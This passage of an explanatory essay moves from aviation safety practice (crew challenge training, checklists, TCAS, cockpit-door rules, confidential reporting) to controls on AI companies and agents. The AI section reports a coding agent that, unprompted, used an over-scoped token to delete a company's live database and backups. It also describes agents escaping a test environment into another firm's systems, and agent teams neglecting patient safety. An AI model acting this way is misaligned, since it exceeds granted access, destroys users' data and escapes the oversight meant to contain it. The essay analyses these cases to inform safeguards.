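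Engineers can reply that they do not rely on the number alone. They can test individual channels for about 300,000 hours without a failure, which supports a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours, and then combine channels that they have worked to keep independent. The FAA says that meeting the numerical limit is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. For new systems without adequate data, it wants a more cautious analysis or design, and manufacturers can relax that caution once experience in service supports doing so.

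This supports the method well as a way to find weak points and compare designs, but gives less support to one in a billion as a prediction. The FAA itself keeps the figure because aircraft in service have been safe, which is close to Downer's view.

The 737 MAX provides evidence for both sides. The 737 had flown for half a century, but that record did not cover MCAS, which was new to commercial aircraft. However, finding the flaw did not require proving a failure rate of one in a billion. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the ban on single points of failure would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

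A technology without a long service record can adopt aviation's ban on catastrophic single failures, along with separation and the search for shared causes, because none of them requires a known failure rate. Drawing the same fault trees would not give it aviation's reliability. Downer makes this argument about nuclear reactors, which are few, vary in design and have had few accidents to learn from. Running a new system for 10,000 hours without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, only that it fails less often than about once every 3,300 hours. Its designers can collect better evidence by introducing it first where a failure would be survivable, and by changing it slowly enough that the earlier hours still count as evidence.

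## How two pilots check each other

Aircraft designers often assume that pilots will notice a problem and respond correctly. Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch what the other misses. But two accidents in the 1970s showed that junior crew members could see a danger and still fail to stop the captain.

On March 27, 1977, a KLM and a Pan Am Boeing 747 were on the same foggy runway at Tenerife, in the Canary Islands. The KLM captain, a senior instructor, began to advance the throttles before the crew had clearance. His first officer pointed this out, and he stopped. The controller then gave the crew a route to follow after takeoff, but not permission to take off. The captain started anyway, and this time the first officer did not challenge him. The flight engineer had heard the Pan Am crew say they would report when they were off the runway, and he asked whether the Pan Am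 plane was clear. The captain said it was, and the engineer did not press him. The aircraft collided seconds later, killing 583 people.

On December 28, 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 reached Portland, Oregon, with a suspected landing-gear fault. The captain circled for about an hour while the crew investigated and prepared the cabin for an emergency landing. The first officer and flight engineer mentioned the fuel several times, but neither insisted on landing. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing 10 people. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the captain for neglecting the fuel and his colleagues' warnings. It also faulted the colleagues for failing either to grasp how urgent the problem was or to make the captain understand it.

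### Crew resource management

Each of these crews had three people, so a fourth would not necessarily have helped. The airlines needed to change how crews talked to one another. NASA held a workshop on the problem in 1979, and United began a training program in 1981. Its successors, called crew resource management (CRM), teach flight crews to share information, challenge one another and use everyone's knowledge.

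The captain still has the final say. But captains learn to ask for objections and explain their plans, and junior pilots learn to state a concern precisely and propose a remedy. On Flight 173, for example, the engineer could have said, "We have 15 minutes of fuel and need to turn toward the runway now." Many airlines also tell pilots to take control if the pilot flying ignores two challenges. Crews practice in a simulator, where they fly a whole trip with a fault and then discuss how they worked together.

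The evidence that this training changes attitudes and behavior is fairly good. In 2001 Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of it. Pilots generally liked the training and usually behaved more as it recommended, but the reviewers could not tell whether it made flying safer. In 2008 Paul O'Connor and colleagues pooled 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behavior. Ratings of behavior are better evidence than attitude questionnaires, because trainees know which answers their instructors want. Crews may still behave differently when they know someone is assessing them.

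Accidents are too rare to show whether the training prevents them. Suppose an airline makes 500,000 flights a year and, without the training, would have one fatal crash per 5 million flights. It would have a 37% chance of getting through a decade without a crash, so a crash-free decade after the training would be very weak evidence that the training worked. Accident rates across the industry have fallen since the 1970s, but aircraft and warning systems have also improved.

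Captain Al Haynes credited crew resource management training with helping his crew after their United DC-10 lost all its hydraulics over Iowa in 1989. He let an off-duty instructor who was traveling as a passenger work the throttles, and 184 of the 296 people aboard survived. The case makes it plausible that the training saves lives, but doesn't show how often.

### One approach and landing

Pilots usually take turns flying, so either may have to check the other, whatever their rank. Suppose the first officer is flying and the captain is monitoring. Details vary between airlines, but an approach goes roughly like this:

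1. Before descending, the first officer explains the planned approach and what they will do if they cannot land. The captain compares this with the charts and the flight computer.
2. When the controller assigns a new altitude, one pilot sets it and the other confirms it. The captain makes a callout, a short required announcement, when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from that altitude.
3. The pilots lower the flaps and landing gear, then run the landing checklist. The captain reads out "landing gear", and the first officer looks at the lights and answers "down, three green". The captain looks too. This method is called challenge and response.
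4. At 1,000 feet above the ground, or 500 at some airlines, the captain checks that the approach is stable. The aircraft must be on the right path at the right speed, with the engines at a suitable power and the flaps and gear set for landing.
5. If the approach is not stable, the captain says so and the first officer must go around, which means adding power, climbing away and either trying again or diverting. They must also go around if they cannot see the runway or its lights by a set height.

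The stability criteria make it easier for a junior pilot to object. A monitoring first officer only has to tell the captain that the aircraft is 20 knots too fast at 1,000 feet, not that the approach looks bad. The pilots also agree to the limit before they have spent ten minutes trying to make the approach work.

The default is to abandon the landing because an unnecessary go-around usually takes a few minutes and some fuel, while a landing that is too fast or too far down the runway can destroy the aircraft. Many airlines therefore let either pilot call a go-around, which the pilot flying must carry out, so a landing needs both pilots' agreement. A junior sailor on an aircraft carrier can similarly halt flying.

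Going around has its own dangers. It is a busy maneuver that crews seldom perform outside the simulator, and some have lost control of the aircraft while doing so. An aircraft nearly out of fuel may not have enough for a second approach. Once the crew has engaged reverse thrust on the runway, they can no longer go around.

Airlines often let only the captain decide to reject a takeoff. Near the decision speed V1, braking can be more dangerous than continuing, and the crew has no time to resolve a disagreement.

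### Checklists in practice

For *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (1990), Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews at one American airline on 72 flights in the late 1980s. A challenge-and-response checklist is meant to provide two kinds of redundancy. Pilots set the controls from memory and then verify them with the list, and each pilot checks the other.

Both kinds of check often disappeared in practice. Some pilots recited the list from memory with the card still in its slot. Some read out an item without looking up to see whether their colleague had set it, and others gave the right answer before looking at the control. To save time, pilots also read several items at once, or set the controls for the first time while reading the list, so no separate check of the settings followed. The exchange could still sound almost correct, as it can when one nurse asks another to double-check something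 after telling them the answer.

An interruption can make a crew miss a checklist. In August 1987, the crew of Northwest Flight 255 took off from Detroit without extending the flaps and slats, which give the wings extra lift at low speed, and 156 people died. New weather and runway information had interrupted them while they taxied. By the time they had dealt with it, they had passed the place where pilots normally began the taxi checklist. A warning system that should have alerted them also failed.

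Degani and Wiener recommended putting the most critical items near the start of a checklist, before anyone is likely to interrupt, and repeating those that might change before takeoff. A pilot should answer with the actual setting, such as the flap angle, instead of "set" or "checked". The last item should be an announcement that the list is complete, because a paper card does not show where the crew stopped.

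They also warned against adding an item every time someone makes a mistake. One airline had 81 items to check between engine start and takeoff on a short-range jet whose pilots might fly many times a day. One airline flying the Boeing 757 had 50 items to check before takeoff, while another had 13. A longer list covers more possible errors but gives pilots more reason to rush or skip it. Managers may still prefer the longer list because an omission would be hard to defend if it contributed to a crash.

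### How many mistakes the other pilot catches

Two decades later, Ben Berman, an airline pilot and researcher, sat in the cockpit on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines. He recorded every departure from procedure that he could see, however small. Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, report 899 of these deviations, an average of 15 per flight:

| Type of deviation | Example | Number | Caught and corrected |
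|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist use | Answering without looking | 194 | 28 (14%) |
| Monitoring | Leaving out a callout | 391 | 22 (6%) |
| Flying and operating the aircraft | Setting a system wrongly | 314 | 111 (35%) |
| Total | | 899 | 161 (18%) |

A single flight offers so many chances to deviate that the crews probably deviated on well under 1% of them. On the 31 flights the researchers analyzed for consequences, 89% of deviations had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. The most common of these was a missing or late callout at 1,000 feet from an assigned altitude, after which the autopilot still leveled off correctly. Another 9% of deviations put the aircraft in an undesirable state, such as the wrong speed or configuration.

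Crews were worst at catching failures in checking. Pilots left out 113 required verifications, and crews caught only one. Another pilot may notice a wrong switch setting because it changes what the aircraft does, but a missing check usually has no visible effect.

About 30 years after Tenerife, rank still seemed to affect monitoring. Monitoring captains caught 28% of first officers' deviations, but monitoring first officers caught only 12% of captains'. The researchers could not tell whether the first officers noticed less or kept quiet more often. Staying quiet is sometimes reasonable, since a pilot who mentions every trivial lapse can make the cockpit tense and may get less attention when something serious happens.

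The crews were also reluctant to go around. Nine approaches were still unstable at the height where the rules required the crew to abandon them, and eight of those crews landed. All eight stabilized the aircraft before touchdown, but one did so only at 200 feet and landed too far along the runway. Nine is a small sample, but the Flight Safety Foundation has estimated that crews abandon only about 3% of unstable approaches. Normalization of deviance begins this way, because each safe landing gives crews another reason to think the limit is too strict.

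Berman was the only observer, so nobody could check his counts, and the pilots knew he was there. Other observers on airline flights, who probably ignored more of the small deviations, found that crews caught 36% of errors. In one simulator study, crews caught 63%.

American investigators found poor monitoring or challenging in 84% of major airline accidents attributed to crew error over a 12-year period, so the second pilot often had a chance to prevent the accident. The 84% figure does not measure how much these failures raise the risk of an accident, because they also occur on safe flights. Berman saw an average of 6.5 monitoring deviations per flight on flights that ended safely.

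Dismukes and Berman suggest making challenges a formal part of the job, so that the monitoring pilot has to say exactly what is wrong, such as "we're twenty knots fast". No pilot did this during the unstable approaches Berman saw, and the airlines did not require it.

Two pilots can also fail for the same reason. In August 2005, a Helios Airways 737 took off from Cyprus with its pressurization control set to manual. The pilots missed this in their preparations and on two checklists, then mistook the warning for a different one. Both passed out from lack of oxygen, and the aircraft flew on autopilot until it ran out of fuel and crashed, killing all 121 people aboard.

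### When a controller and a computer disagree

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. When two equipped aircraft get too close, their systems exchange signals, and one crew gets a command to climb and the other a command to descend.

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled a visual warning on his screen. It had also disabled the main telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him.

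Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but a more senior pilot answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, unaware of the TCAS instructions, repeated his order. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

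Both crews could have avoided the collision by following TCAS. They probably could also have avoided it by both following the controller, because the 757 would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. The danger came from one crew following TCAS while the other followed the controller. The rules at the time did not make clear which took priority, and a near-collision over Japan in January 2001 had already revealed the problem.

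In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations aviation agency, made clear that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path. TCAS is a sensible choice for the final seconds because it coordinates the two aircraft directly and updates faster than a controller's radar. It is not always right, but ranking it above the controller means the two crews do not have to decide separately which to follow.

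### The locked cockpit door

After the September 11 attacks, airlines installed reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. Crew members outside could enter an emergency code if the pilots were unconscious, but someone inside could override it, because a hijacker might force a flight attendant to reveal the code.

On March 24, 2015, the captain of a Germanwings A320 left the cockpit during a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps. The captain tried to break down the door, but its designers had assumed that any threat would come from outside the cockpit, and it held. The crash killed all 150 people aboard.

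Within days, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that at least two authorized people be in the cockpit at all times. Aviation News Online's *EASA AD enforces two in cockpit rule* notes that the agency also accepted equivalent precautions. When one pilot left to use the toilet, a flight attendant would normally come in.

EASA relaxed this rule in July 2016, after asking airlines and others how it was working, and let each airline assess the risks and decide whether to keep it. One of EASA's conditions, reproduced in OPSGROUP's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2016), was that airlines assess the danger of taking a crew member away from the cabin. German airlines dropped the rule in 2017, arguing partly that swapping people kept the cockpit door open longer and made it easier for an attacker to get in.

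EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (May 2026) went back to recommending two people in the cockpit at all times, mainly because a pilot left alone might become incapacitated. This happened on a Lufthansa flight in February 2024, when the first officer had a seizure while the captain was in the toilet. The autopilot flew the aircraft for about ten minutes with nobody monitoring it. EASA also says that experience in the United States, China, Japan and at some European airlines suggests the rule's risks do not outweigh the danger of a pilot being locked out.

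The recommendation is not binding, and an airline can use other measures if it shows that they are equally safe. The second person's main jobs are to raise the alarm and operate the door so the other pilot can get back in. A flight attendant cannot take over the flying and may not recognize a subtle wrong input. The rule works well if the pilot at the controls has a seizure, but it is less certain to stop a pilot who wants to crash, who might attack the attendant or act too quickly. Deliberate crashes are so rare that airline records are unlikely to show how many the rule prevents.

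### Flying with one pilot at the controls

Manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit for much longer. EASA requires two pilots at the controls of all commercial jets, and of other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. According to Travel Tomorrow, Airbus and Dassault applied between 2019 and 2022 for approval of "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot rests during the cruise while the other flies. Airbus argues that new technology would let pilots organize their time better. Long-haul flights now often carry a third or fourth pilot so the others can rest, and the proposal is meant to reduce the number of extra pilots.

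EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether this would be as safe as flying with two. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that equal safety could not currently be demonstrated. They found several problems:

- A fellow pilot took about 90 seconds on average to detect an incapacitated colleague in one simulator study. Existing sensors are less reliable, especially when a pilot is only partly impaired.
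- A pilot who has just woken up may think poorly for up to 35 minutes. In an emergency, the pilot flying might need help at once, and crews in the simulator found it hard to follow a fixed recovery time.
- Nobody had found an adequate replacement for cross-checking. One pilot flying alone in a simulator chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected this only after the second pilot returned.
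- Healthy pilots need the toilet about every two hours, and each period alone would last two to two and a half.

The manufacturers had not shared details of all their planned systems, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work. They therefore concluded that the proposal's safety is unproven, which is a weaker finding than that it is dangerous. One pilot may already fly alone while the other naps in their seat for up to 45 minutes, but aviation usually puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a change. The expected savings also look small, because the researchers assumed that limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same.

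Pilots' unions oppose the plan outright. Their international federation, IFALPA, told ICAO that automation can make a two-pilot crew safer but cannot make up for a missing pilot. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation brought cabin crew, controllers and engineers into the campaign. Its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* describes the proposal as cost-cutting. The unions want to protect jobs and the manufacturers want to sell aircraft, so the independent study deserves more weight than either side's claims.

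EASA has not approved the proposal. It originally planned to decide in 2027 but has delayed the decision to 2030, according to Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025). After the study, EASA said it would need more research and new technology before going further, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). The president of ALPA, the largest North American pilots' union, said in *RCO Update* (2025) that the push for a reduced-crew Airbus A350 by 2026 had stalled.

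In September 2026 the FAA stopped granting exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets designed for two. The National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of some other Citations also flown by one pilot, so the comparison does not measure how much a second pilot helps. The FAA also found falsified records and improper pilot tests, which suggests some operators were not meeting the conditions meant to make flying alone safe.

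### Reporting mistakes in confidence

Most errors in a cockpit do no damage, so often only the crew knows about them. Airlines can learn from these errors only if pilots report them.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early after a misunderstanding and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. A United crew had nearly hit the same mountain six weeks earlier after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The FAA set up a national reporting program the next year. Pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

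Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all send reports. NASA removes the names before adding a report to its database and gives the sender a dated receipt. If the FAA later finds that the sender broke a rule, it records the violation but waives any fine or suspension, provided that:

- the violation was not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified;
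- the FAA has not found another violation by that person in the previous five years;
- the person sent the report within ten days.

The FAA waives some punishments to learn about hazards it would otherwise miss. A careless pilot may escape a suspension, but the FAA can still punish deliberate or repeated violations.

NASA's analysts, many of them former pilots and controllers, read the reports and alert the FAA, airports or manufacturers to urgent hazards. Researchers also use the database to find weaknesses in procedures. In one report, a captain described nearly taking off without flaps after another airline bought his company. The new owner had replaced a checklist that made sure crews extended the flaps after taxiing on one engine. Degani and Wiener used this case to argue that merging airlines should compare their checklists before discarding either one. According to Dismukes and Berman,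 many airlines later revised their checklists using Degani and Wiener's guidance.

The reports cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes (2003) found that about 6% of 1,299 randomly chosen reports described pilots' memory failures. The true share of incidents could be much higher or lower. For example, pilots will not report a memory failure they never notice. Flight-data recordings and cockpit observers can fill some of these gaps.

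It is harder to get pilots to report illness than mistakes. Lubitz had hidden his illness from Germanwings, and French investigators thought that fear of losing the right to fly had probably discouraged him from seeking help through his employer. European airlines must now give pilots access to peer support programs, where they can talk in confidence to a trained colleague. But a pilot who admits to a serious illness may still have to stop flying, whereas one who admits to a missed checklist item usually does not.

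## Limiting single-person authority in AI companies and AI agents

AI companies also take irreversible actions, but they have had far less time than airlines to learn from mistakes. One danger is losing control of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. Once someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, nobody can recall the copies, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, out of reach of the developer's monitoring. A company that keeps the weights and offers the model only through its own servers can still change it or switch it off, though it cannot undo harm that users have already done.

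AI agents are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. They can delete data, send money or change a system that customers are using. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI report of a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into another company's live systems.

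### How an agent deleted a company's database

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the backups. Some rental firms could not find records for customers arriving to collect their cars.

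The agent had been working in a staging environment, where developers test changes away from the live system. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent hit a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it without being told to. It used an access token from a developer's machine. The token was for a limited purpose but worked across PocketOS's whole account at Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. The command, which Abdelwahab reproduces in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, was a single web request naming the storage volume to delete. Railway's system did not require confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume.

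Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion command from software took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on April 13. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window covered only website deletions.

Railway recovered the PocketOS data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Techzine's report that some recent data could not be recovered probably describes the situation before the recovery. Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that it would now also delay deletions by software for 48 hours.

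Clearer written instructions would have been a weak remedy, because nothing forces an agent to follow them. Even if the agent acted unwisely, a token that worked only in staging would have made the deletion impossible, and backups stored elsewhere would have made it much less serious.

### Two-party control of model weights

The PocketOS token was dangerous partly because it worked even when no one needed it. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended that AI companies give no employee permanent access to critical systems. An employee who needed access would give a coworker a business reason, and the coworker could grant access for a limited time. Anthropic wanted this "two-party control" to cover every system used to develop, train, host or deploy the most capable models, and said it was introducing the practice itself.

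Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes an automated version for access to model weights:

1. The employee proves their identity with a physical security key.
2. The employee gives a justification for the request.
3. A second person authorizes it at the time.
4. The access expires automatically after a limited period, whose length Anthropic does not give.

A thief who takes over one employee's account should therefore not be able to reach the weights with that account alone. The physical key also makes it harder to carry out a theft like the one at Bangladesh Bank, where the thieves stole the credentials for every stage of approval.

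The protection is weaker against employees. Anthropic's 2025 standard covers theft by "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights and cannot request it. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it, and employees working for a foreign state. The standard therefore does not cover theft by the people who can use the two-party system. The second approver still makes theft harder for anyone acting alone, but two colleagues could collude, or one could approve a plausible request without checking it. Anthropic also listed reducing the number of exceptions and bypasses as unfinished work.

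Anthropic has also begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a control that does not rely on a colleague's judgment. If the weights filled one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second, for example, copying them out would take nearly 12 days, which would give security staff time to notice. The company called its first limits preliminary. It also requires extra reviews for some changes to security software, since anyone who could edit that software alone might be able to remove the two-party rule.

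Two-party control requires two people to access a model's weights, but it does not prevent one person from deciding what happens to them. If a chief executive ordered the company to publish the weights, two employees could carry out the order without breaking the access procedure.

### Who can order a release

The safety policies that leading AI companies published in 2025 differed in who had authority over safety decisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left the main decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then one of the company's co-founders. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gave the final decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive chose. An internal safety group made recommendations, and the board could reverse the decision. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework assigned approval of its safety plans to internal councils.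 The companies revise these policies often.

On paper, Anthropic's arrangement required two people to agree, while OpenAI's let one person decide, with a board that could step in. The practical difference may be smaller, because an officer who works for the chief executive may hesitate to refuse, as may a defense secretary who has to certify a president's launch order. A board's power to reverse a decision is useful while a model runs on the company's own servers but does little once the weights are public, so the board would have to approve releasing them beforehand.

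Barkett and colleagues want to let safety staff delay or halt a release and to bar the managers responsible for shipping it from overruling them. Managers would have to answer safety objections in writing, and staff could take an objection to someone outside the managers' chain of command. The company would need positive evidence of safety to continue at each stage of a release, and a lack of proven danger would not be enough.

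These rules would make a wrongful release less likely, but they would also let an overcautious safety team hold back a useful product or an urgent security fix. Most delayed releases can go ahead later, so the delay is usually tolerable, but a company may lose customers to a faster competitor and might weaken its own rules to avoid that.

AI companies largely write their own safety standards, test their own models against them and decide whether the models pass. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections before establishing that the model needed them, and reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed it did not. The choice was cautious, but nobody outside the company had to approve it or any later reversal. Barkett and colleagues compare such arrangements to the FAA's reliance on Boeing employees to approve parts of the 737 MAX.

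### Approval rules for agents

An agent may take hundreds of actions in an hour, too many for people to discuss each one. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "approval gate" that sorts actions by whether someone can reverse them and how much damage they could do. The software first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. For instance, an agent might be free to read files and edit a test copy but need approval to send a payment.

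The sorting works only if the software can tell what an action will affect. A rule allowing deletions in staging would not have protected PocketOS if the software had assumed that every command from a staging task affected only staging. The airmen at Minot made a similar mistake when they handled nuclear missiles as if they were harmless. Huang and Zhou therefore also recommend restricting which files and network connections an agent can use and how much it can spend.

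**Waiting periods.** Railway's 48-hour delay lets a customer undo a mistaken deletion without having to approve every deletion in advance. As with delayed payments, someone has to notice the mistake in time. April 24 was a Friday, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday. That was probably long enough for PocketOS, whose customers were renting out cars that weekend, but a company that works only on weekdays might not have discovered the loss until Monday. The agent must also be unable to cancel the delay. The delay must come before the irreversible step, because a company can't take back a sent email or published weights.

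Many small actions can add up to something irreversible even if each seems acceptable. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes giving each action by a military AI agent an irreversibility score from 0 to 1 and adding up the scores. When the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must stop until a person authorizes it to continue. Groups of agents also share a limit. In the paper's invented example, eight surveillance drones have a limit of 5 each and a shared limit of 25, so the group would reach its limit if each drone's total were a little over 3.

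Sahoo has not tested the proposal. If a company used the budget alone, with a limit of 5, an agent could take five actions with the maximum score before it had to stop. Severe actions therefore need their own approval rule, however much of the budget remains. Someone also has to assign the scores, and may mistakenly give a low one to an action that only looks minor.

If software asks for approval too often, people may start clicking "approve" without reading, which Huang and Zhou call approval fatigue. They offer no measurements of it, but evidence from other fields makes it plausible. Nurses rarely did their required double-checks independently, and some pilots answered checklist items without looking at the controls. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful. Someone who approves everything will approve a harmful request only about once in 200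 working days, so they will come to see reading the requests as a waste of time.

To avoid this problem, designers must decide which interruptions to remove. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe their experimental system, which asks people to approve high-stakes actions but otherwise interrupts them as little as possible. They note that nobody has a reliable record of when an interruption would have been right, so it is hard to tune when the system should interrupt. The system also lets one person run several tasks at once, which they say is limited mainly by the person's ability to supervise all the agents.

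A company has even less control once its agents deal with other companies' agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can set rules for every agent only within its own systems. Agents from several companies need shared rules, and on the open internet there may be nobody to enforce them.

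### Diffusion of responsibility in agent teams

Companies can also have agents check one another. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams of agents act as safely as a single agent running on the same model. In one task, agents built software to decide which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Doing both was impossible because 28 patients had sepsis, so the software would have to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged everyone else at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

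In the study, either one agent did the whole job or a manager agent divided it among eight others. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. But when agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A company therefore cannot assume that a model that works safely in a team on one task will do so on another.

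The main explanation for the sepsis result was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely than the single agent to test the finished software, discover that it missed patients, and try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviors accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The connection was much less clear for the news recommender. Another Claude model classified the agents' behavior from transcripts with access to each run's outcome, which may have biased the results.

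The researchers then changed how the teams worked on the sepsis task:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents reviewed one another's work, with or without instructions to look for safety problems | Did not reliably close the gap |
| Agents shared a group chat | Helped partly with two models |
| Every coding agent was responsible for the safety of the whole system | Did not reliably close the gap |
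| The manager wrote a safety specification | Helped modestly and inconsistently |
| One agent was responsible for overall safety and could change any file | Helped with three models, but unevenly with the other two |
| The team had both a safety specification and a safety lead | Consistently brought teams back to the single agent's level |

Making one agent, the safety lead, responsible and giving it the power to act worked better than making every agent responsible. This need not contradict the case for dividing authority, because the lead helped by fixing problems that the other agents were leaving alone. But because the lead can change any file, its own mistakes are a new danger. A company could let the lead halt the work or repair a test version, and require separate approval before the software reaches real patients.

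These tasks forced agents to trade safety against cost or popularity, so the gaps may be smaller in ordinary work. The study also covered only Anthropic's models. Still, it shows that adding reviewers does not reliably make an agent team safer.

### Why copies of one model are poor independent checkers

All the agents in each team ran on the same model, so Srinivasan and colleagues could not test whether a mixture of models would have done better. Because copies of one model have the same weights, a misleading document or an unfamiliar situation is likely to mislead them all, even if their wording varies.

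As with human approvers, adding more copies of a model does not remove the mistakes they share. If a model approves 2% of harmful actions, and half of those are cases that every copy gets wrong, ten copies that must all agree would still approve 1% of harmful actions.

Using models from different developers should help, but probably not that much, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. The programmers in Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment also made many of the same errors despite working separately.

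Giving the checker different evidence may be more useful. Huang and Zhou cite research finding that language models cannot reliably correct themselves without outside feedback, and do better when they check their work with a tool, such as a calculator or software tests. Before approving a deletion, a second agent could check the hosting company's system to see whether customers are using the database, instead of reading the first agent's explanation.

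Copies of the same model can still catch some of each other's mistakes. The safety lead in the sepsis experiment ran on the same model as its colleagues and still helped, because much of the problem was that no agent was testing the whole system. A copy is much less likely to help when the model would misjudge the evidence even after looking at it.

### Whether high-reliability practices would work in AI companies

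Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that AI is not so new that its developers must reinvent safety. They argue that before many past disasters, people inside the organizations knew about the hazards, but incentives, constant time pressure and poor communication kept anyone from acting. A company can work on these problems without fully understanding its models. Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety roles, clear records of who is responsible for each requirement, and rewards for habitual critics.

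*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) proposes applying ideas from organizational research to AI agents themselves, for example to decide how to divide work among them. But it warns against treating agents like employees, since an agent may not stick to its assigned role over a long exchange.

Skeptics doubt that practices from aircraft carriers and airlines suit AI research. Flight crews repeat well-understood tasks and usually find out quickly if something has gone wrong. AI researchers keep building systems that nobody has run before, they disagree about which risks matter most, and any harm may come much later or fall on other people. A checklist helps little if nobody knows what belongs on it. Skeptics expect staff to follow expensive, ill-fitting procedures only for show, and then to get used to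 ignoring them.

Some skeptics think AI companies could benefit from copying confidential reporting and the training that teaches junior pilots to challenge a captain. They are less sure about deference to expertise, one of the five high-reliability principles, because the person who knows most about building a model may know little about security. Kroll and colleagues share some of the skeptics' worry about empty ritual and criticize audits and paperwork that nobody has shown to reduce harm. The weak evidence from the hospital programs is another reason for caution.

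The skeptics' argument is strongest for judging whether a new model is dangerous. It is much weaker for controlling access to weights, deleting databases or installing software on live systems, because companies do these things often, understand them fairly well and can rehearse failures safely.

Barkett and colleagues think AI companies may already be drifting toward an accident through normalization of deviance, the process that Vaughan described at NASA. They identify four causes. Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle, and each release without a disaster makes the next seem safer than it is. Safety teams' warnings may not reach the people who decide on releases, and outside overseers depend on the companies for expertise.

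The paper concedes that its evidence is consistent with this drift but does not prove it. Its historical cases are three famous disasters, so they cannot show how often organizations with the same problems avoid an accident. AI companies also talk about their risks much more openly than NASA or Boeing did. When a company revises its safety policy, it may be lowering its standards or learning from experience.

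Barkett and colleagues suggest comparing the dates of such policy revisions with those of safety findings and competitors' releases. If companies are learning, their policies should change after new safety findings, whereas if they are drifting, the rules should loosen after competitors' releases. Learning and drift will sometimes be hard to separate, because a competitor's release can also provide new evidence about what is safe.
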